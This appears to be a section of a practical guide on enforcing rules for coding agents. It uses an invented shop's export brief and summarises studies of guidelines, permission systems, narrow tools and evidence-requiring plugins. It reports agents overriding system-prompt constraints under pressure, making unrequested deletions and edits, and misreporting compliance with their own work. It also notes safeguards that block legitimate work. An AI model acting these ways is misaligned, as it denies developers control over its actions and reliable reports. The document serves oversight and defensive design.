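*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* provides better, experimental evidence that agents override rules. GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 were given realistic, multi-step coding tasks with a constraint in the system prompt. The models broke the constraint more often when it opposed values they hold strongly, such as security and privacy. Longer contexts and pressure from the surroundings, such as arguments against the constraint in code comments, also led to more violations.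 Under sustained pressure, the models sometimes broke even constraints that favoured security.

For the online shop, this suggests that "include full card numbers in the test export" is riskier to rely on than "never export card numbers". The agent may well be right to resist the first instruction, but a developer with a legitimate reason for such an instruction should check whether the agent followed it.

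### What the harness can refuse

An instruction file affects which tool calls the model sends, while a permission rule affects which of those calls the harness carries out, regardless of why the model sent them.

| Control | When it acts | What happens when the agent breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | While the model chooses its next step | Nothing, unless someone notices |
| Permission rule | Before the harness runs a tool call | The harness refuses, or asks the developer |
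| Hook before a tool call | At the same point, through the developer's own script | The script examines the call and can reject it |
| Linter | After the agent has written code | The linter reports a forbidden pattern, such as a banned import |
| Test | When the code runs | The test fails on forbidden behaviour |

Linters and tests inspect code, but they block nothing by themselves. If the instruction file tells the agent to run the linter, the agent can forget to run it or ignore the result, so the linter is no more reliable than the instruction. It becomes a barrier when something else blocks the change after a failure, such as a hook that runs before a commit or a server that controls merges. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the linter's settings or the test.

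Claude Code and Codex both have permission settings. Claude Code's plan mode is a common example of enforcement, because it doesn't rely on the model to follow an instruction not to edit.

### Written guidelines, narrower tools and hard limits

Do and colleagues compared several of these approaches on their benchmark of unrequested changes. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash in two harnesses, smolagents and OpenHands. One version of each agent received guidelines about understanding the code and staying within the task. The researchers call these "Permission Rules", but they were only text in the prompt. Another version received five narrower tools, including one that can change only the body of a named function. A third version combined guidelines and tools, and a separate model chose the relevant ones for each task.

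The published average covers eleven measures. Two of them, whether the agent failed the task and whether it read the right files, don't measure prohibited actions, so the table also gives an average of the other nine, calculated from the published figures. Those nine cover broken syntax, unrequested changes to code, files and the environment, and excessive use of resources. Lower scores are better.

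| Version | smolagents: all eleven | smolagents: nine | OpenHands: all eleven | OpenHands: nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 12.8% | 6.2% | 18.2% | 11.1% |
| Written guidelines | 13.0% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 9.4% |
| Narrower tools | 10.5% | 2.2% | 15.8% | 8.7% |
| Guidelines and tools, chosen per task | 6.1% | 2.5% | 12.3% | 7.5% |

In smolagents, the guidelines made things slightly worse overall. The agent deleted files unasked in 5.0% of runs, up from 3.3%, and failed 44.0% of tasks, up from 32.1%. In OpenHands, the guidelines reduced unnecessary changes to the environment from 26.2% to 17.6% and updates to unrelated files from 15.2% to 10.7%. But unwanted edits to function bodies and their descriptions rose from 16.9% to 18.6%. Do and colleagues conclude that a prompt can make an agent aware of a boundary without giving it suitable tools for staying inside it. That fits smolagents better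 than OpenHands, where the guidelines did nearly as well as the tools on the nine measures.

The tools had less effect in OpenHands because agents could still use the ordinary file editor and shell. Narrow tools restrict an agent only if they replace the broader ones.

The researchers also tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a policy and blocks what the policy doesn't allow. They wrote the policies by hand for each type of task. For example, an agent completing a function could modify only the file containing it. With these policies in place, the share of tasks that failed fell from 32.1% to 29.0% in smolagents and from 40.1% to 30.1% in OpenHands. It probably helped that the researchers knew in advance which file operations each task needed, which developers often don't know.

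Progent couldn't control which edits the agent made inside a permitted file. In OpenHands, the agent still made unwanted changes to function bodies or descriptions in 13.4% of runs. A permission rule can keep an agent out of the payment module, but it can't block unnecessary edits to the order module while allowing necessary ones.

These results all come from a 2025 model that made many mistakes without help. The guidelines were also broad advice, so the results give little evidence about a specific instruction such as "add no new dependencies", which a newer agent may follow nearly every time.

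### Requiring evidence before the next step

Some rules can't be enforced through permissions but are too important to leave in a file. For such rules, *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plugin that attaches the developer's rules to the steps of the agent's plan. Before the agent can mark a step as complete, it must submit evidence, such as the relevant code, that it complied with each rule marked as strict. If evidence is missing, the command that completes the step returns an error listing the rules that still need it. The developer can also require a unit test.

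The researchers ran Cline with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nine tasks in two web applications they had built, once under each of four conditions. Two software engineers scored the results.

| Condition | Rules followed | Features complete |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in AGENTS.md only | 51% | 64% |
| Agent also marks steps as complete | 55% | 65% |
| Rules attached to steps in the plan | 68% | 61% |
| Rules attached, and evidence required | 80% | 77% |

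Attaching the rules to steps in the plan accounted for the largest part of the improvement (13 of 29 points), although that gain alone wasn't statistically significant. The result fits Dai and Wang's advice to say at which stage a rule applies. Then requiring the agent to provide evidence added 12 points. The differences in completed features weren't statistically significant.

Compliance with rules about process, such as asking before a destructive action, rose most, from 35% to 87%. Compliance with rules about the code itself rose from 59% to 75%. Ma and colleagues point out that an agent can pick up a naming convention from existing code, but nothing in the code shows that it should ask first.

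Twelve experienced developers then used the plugin with Codex on two tasks each. The enforced rules passed in 60 of 77 cases on the first task and 84 of 89 on the second. The participants had rewritten 13 rules that went wrong on the first task, and 12 of those worked on the second. The researchers see this as support for refining rules, but no comparison group kept the old wording on a new task, so some of those rules might have worked on the second task without being rewritten.

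In the user study, one participant prohibited exposing personal information to users, and the agent left out the customer identifier because it took that to be personal information. The agent obeyed the rule but damaged the feature, which could easily happen in an order export too. The participant then added a list of what did and didn't count as personal information. Stricter enforcement of the original rule couldn't have replaced that change in wording.

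The agent whose work is in question also produces the evidence. Ma and colleagues warn that this evidence is no formal guarantee and that developers may trust it too much. One participant said that with such proof "you don't have to look inside the codebase". In Tang and colleagues' logs, 22.58% of the episodes involved an agent misreporting its own work. In more than a quarter of those, the agent had also violated a constraint, typically by reporting a condition as met when it wasn't. A test that runs outside the agent's control is safer evidence than a summary the agent writes.

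### Which lines of the export brief a machine can check

A program can verify some of the brief's four lines more fully than others. The checks below are suggestions for this invented shop, and no experiment has tested them.

| Line | What a machine can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Optimise for low memory use | A test exports a million made-up orders and fails above a fixed limit | Whether the limit is sensible, and whether a simpler design would have stayed below it |
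| 2. Add no new dependencies | A merge check compares the dependency file and lockfile with the previous version | Whether the agent wrote a poor substitute for a library |
| 3. Introduce no background jobs | A linter bans imports of job-queue libraries, and a test requires the file in the same response | Whether some other code amounts to a background job |
| 4. If they conflict, keep both constraints and report the memory cost | The checks for lines 2 and 3, plus an automatic memory measurement | Whether there was a real conflict, and whether the explanation is honest |

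Line 2 is the easiest to enforce. A check on the dependency file is more reliable than a permission rule against particular install commands, because it tests the result and doesn't need a complete list of commands. A permission rule acts earlier, though, so the agent gets the refusal before it has written code that needs the package. Using both makes sense if the prohibition is important.

Line 1 can be checked only after the developer replaces "low" with a number. Line 4 is the hardest to automate because a priority statement guides a decision. Suppose the memory test fails because the database driver loads every row at once. A strict merge check would reject the change, even though under the brief, the agent should accept the higher memory use and report it. The memory test should therefore warn a person, while the dependency check can block the merge.

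Written prohibitions are still needed alongside these checks. An agent that learns about the dependency rule only from a failed merge check may have to rewrite the whole export. Stating the rule in the brief helps keep the agent from using the library in the first place, and the check catches any violations that still occur.

### What enforcement costs

Enforcement takes time to set up. Do and colleagues had to write a policy for each type of task, and ZORO is a Python package that each project must install. ZORO also used about four times as many tokens as ordinary sessions. Five of the twelve participants found it increased their mental load, partly because they had to read so much text and switch between two windows. Ma and colleagues suggest using linters and similar programs for rules that don't need a language model, which would use fewer tokens.

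A block can also stop legitimate work. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has since had to reduce unnecessary interruptions. In Do and colleagues' smolagents test, the narrower tools cut unwanted changes sharply, but failed tasks rose from 32.1% to 52.6%. The researchers say the full set of tools caused problems because it gave the agent too many to choose from. When a second model offered the agent only the relevant tools and guidelines, failed tasks fell to 23.9%.

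A rough calculation can show whether a block is worthwhile. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent would break the rule on a given task, $H$ the time needed to repair the damage, $b$ the chance that the block stops legitimate work, $C$ the time needed to sort that out, and $s$ the set-up time per task. The block saves time if

$$qH > bC + s.$$

As an invented example, suppose an hour of set-up covers 500 tasks, so $s$ is 0.12 minutes, and a false block takes 10 minutes to resolve. Suppose also that an agent adds an unwanted package in 3% of tasks and that removing one takes 30 minutes, so the expected damage is 0.9 minutes per task. If 5% of tasks legitimately need a new package, the block takes 0.62 minutes per task and is just worth having. If 10% do, it takes 1.12 minutes, and the written rule plus a review is the better choice.

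An agent might have only a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of deleting the shop's production database, but recovery could take 200 hours. The expected loss is then 1.2 minutes per task, compared with 0.22 minutes for a block that interferes with 1% of tasks. The developer should therefore keep production credentials away from the agent, even if it has never tried to use them.

A false block also does more harm when nobody is there to resolve it. If the harness stops at midnight to ask about a package, the developer may find a half-finished export in the morning. For the dependency rule, the harness could refuse the installation and let the agent complete everything else, as the longer version of the rule already requires. For the database, the harness should stop and wait.
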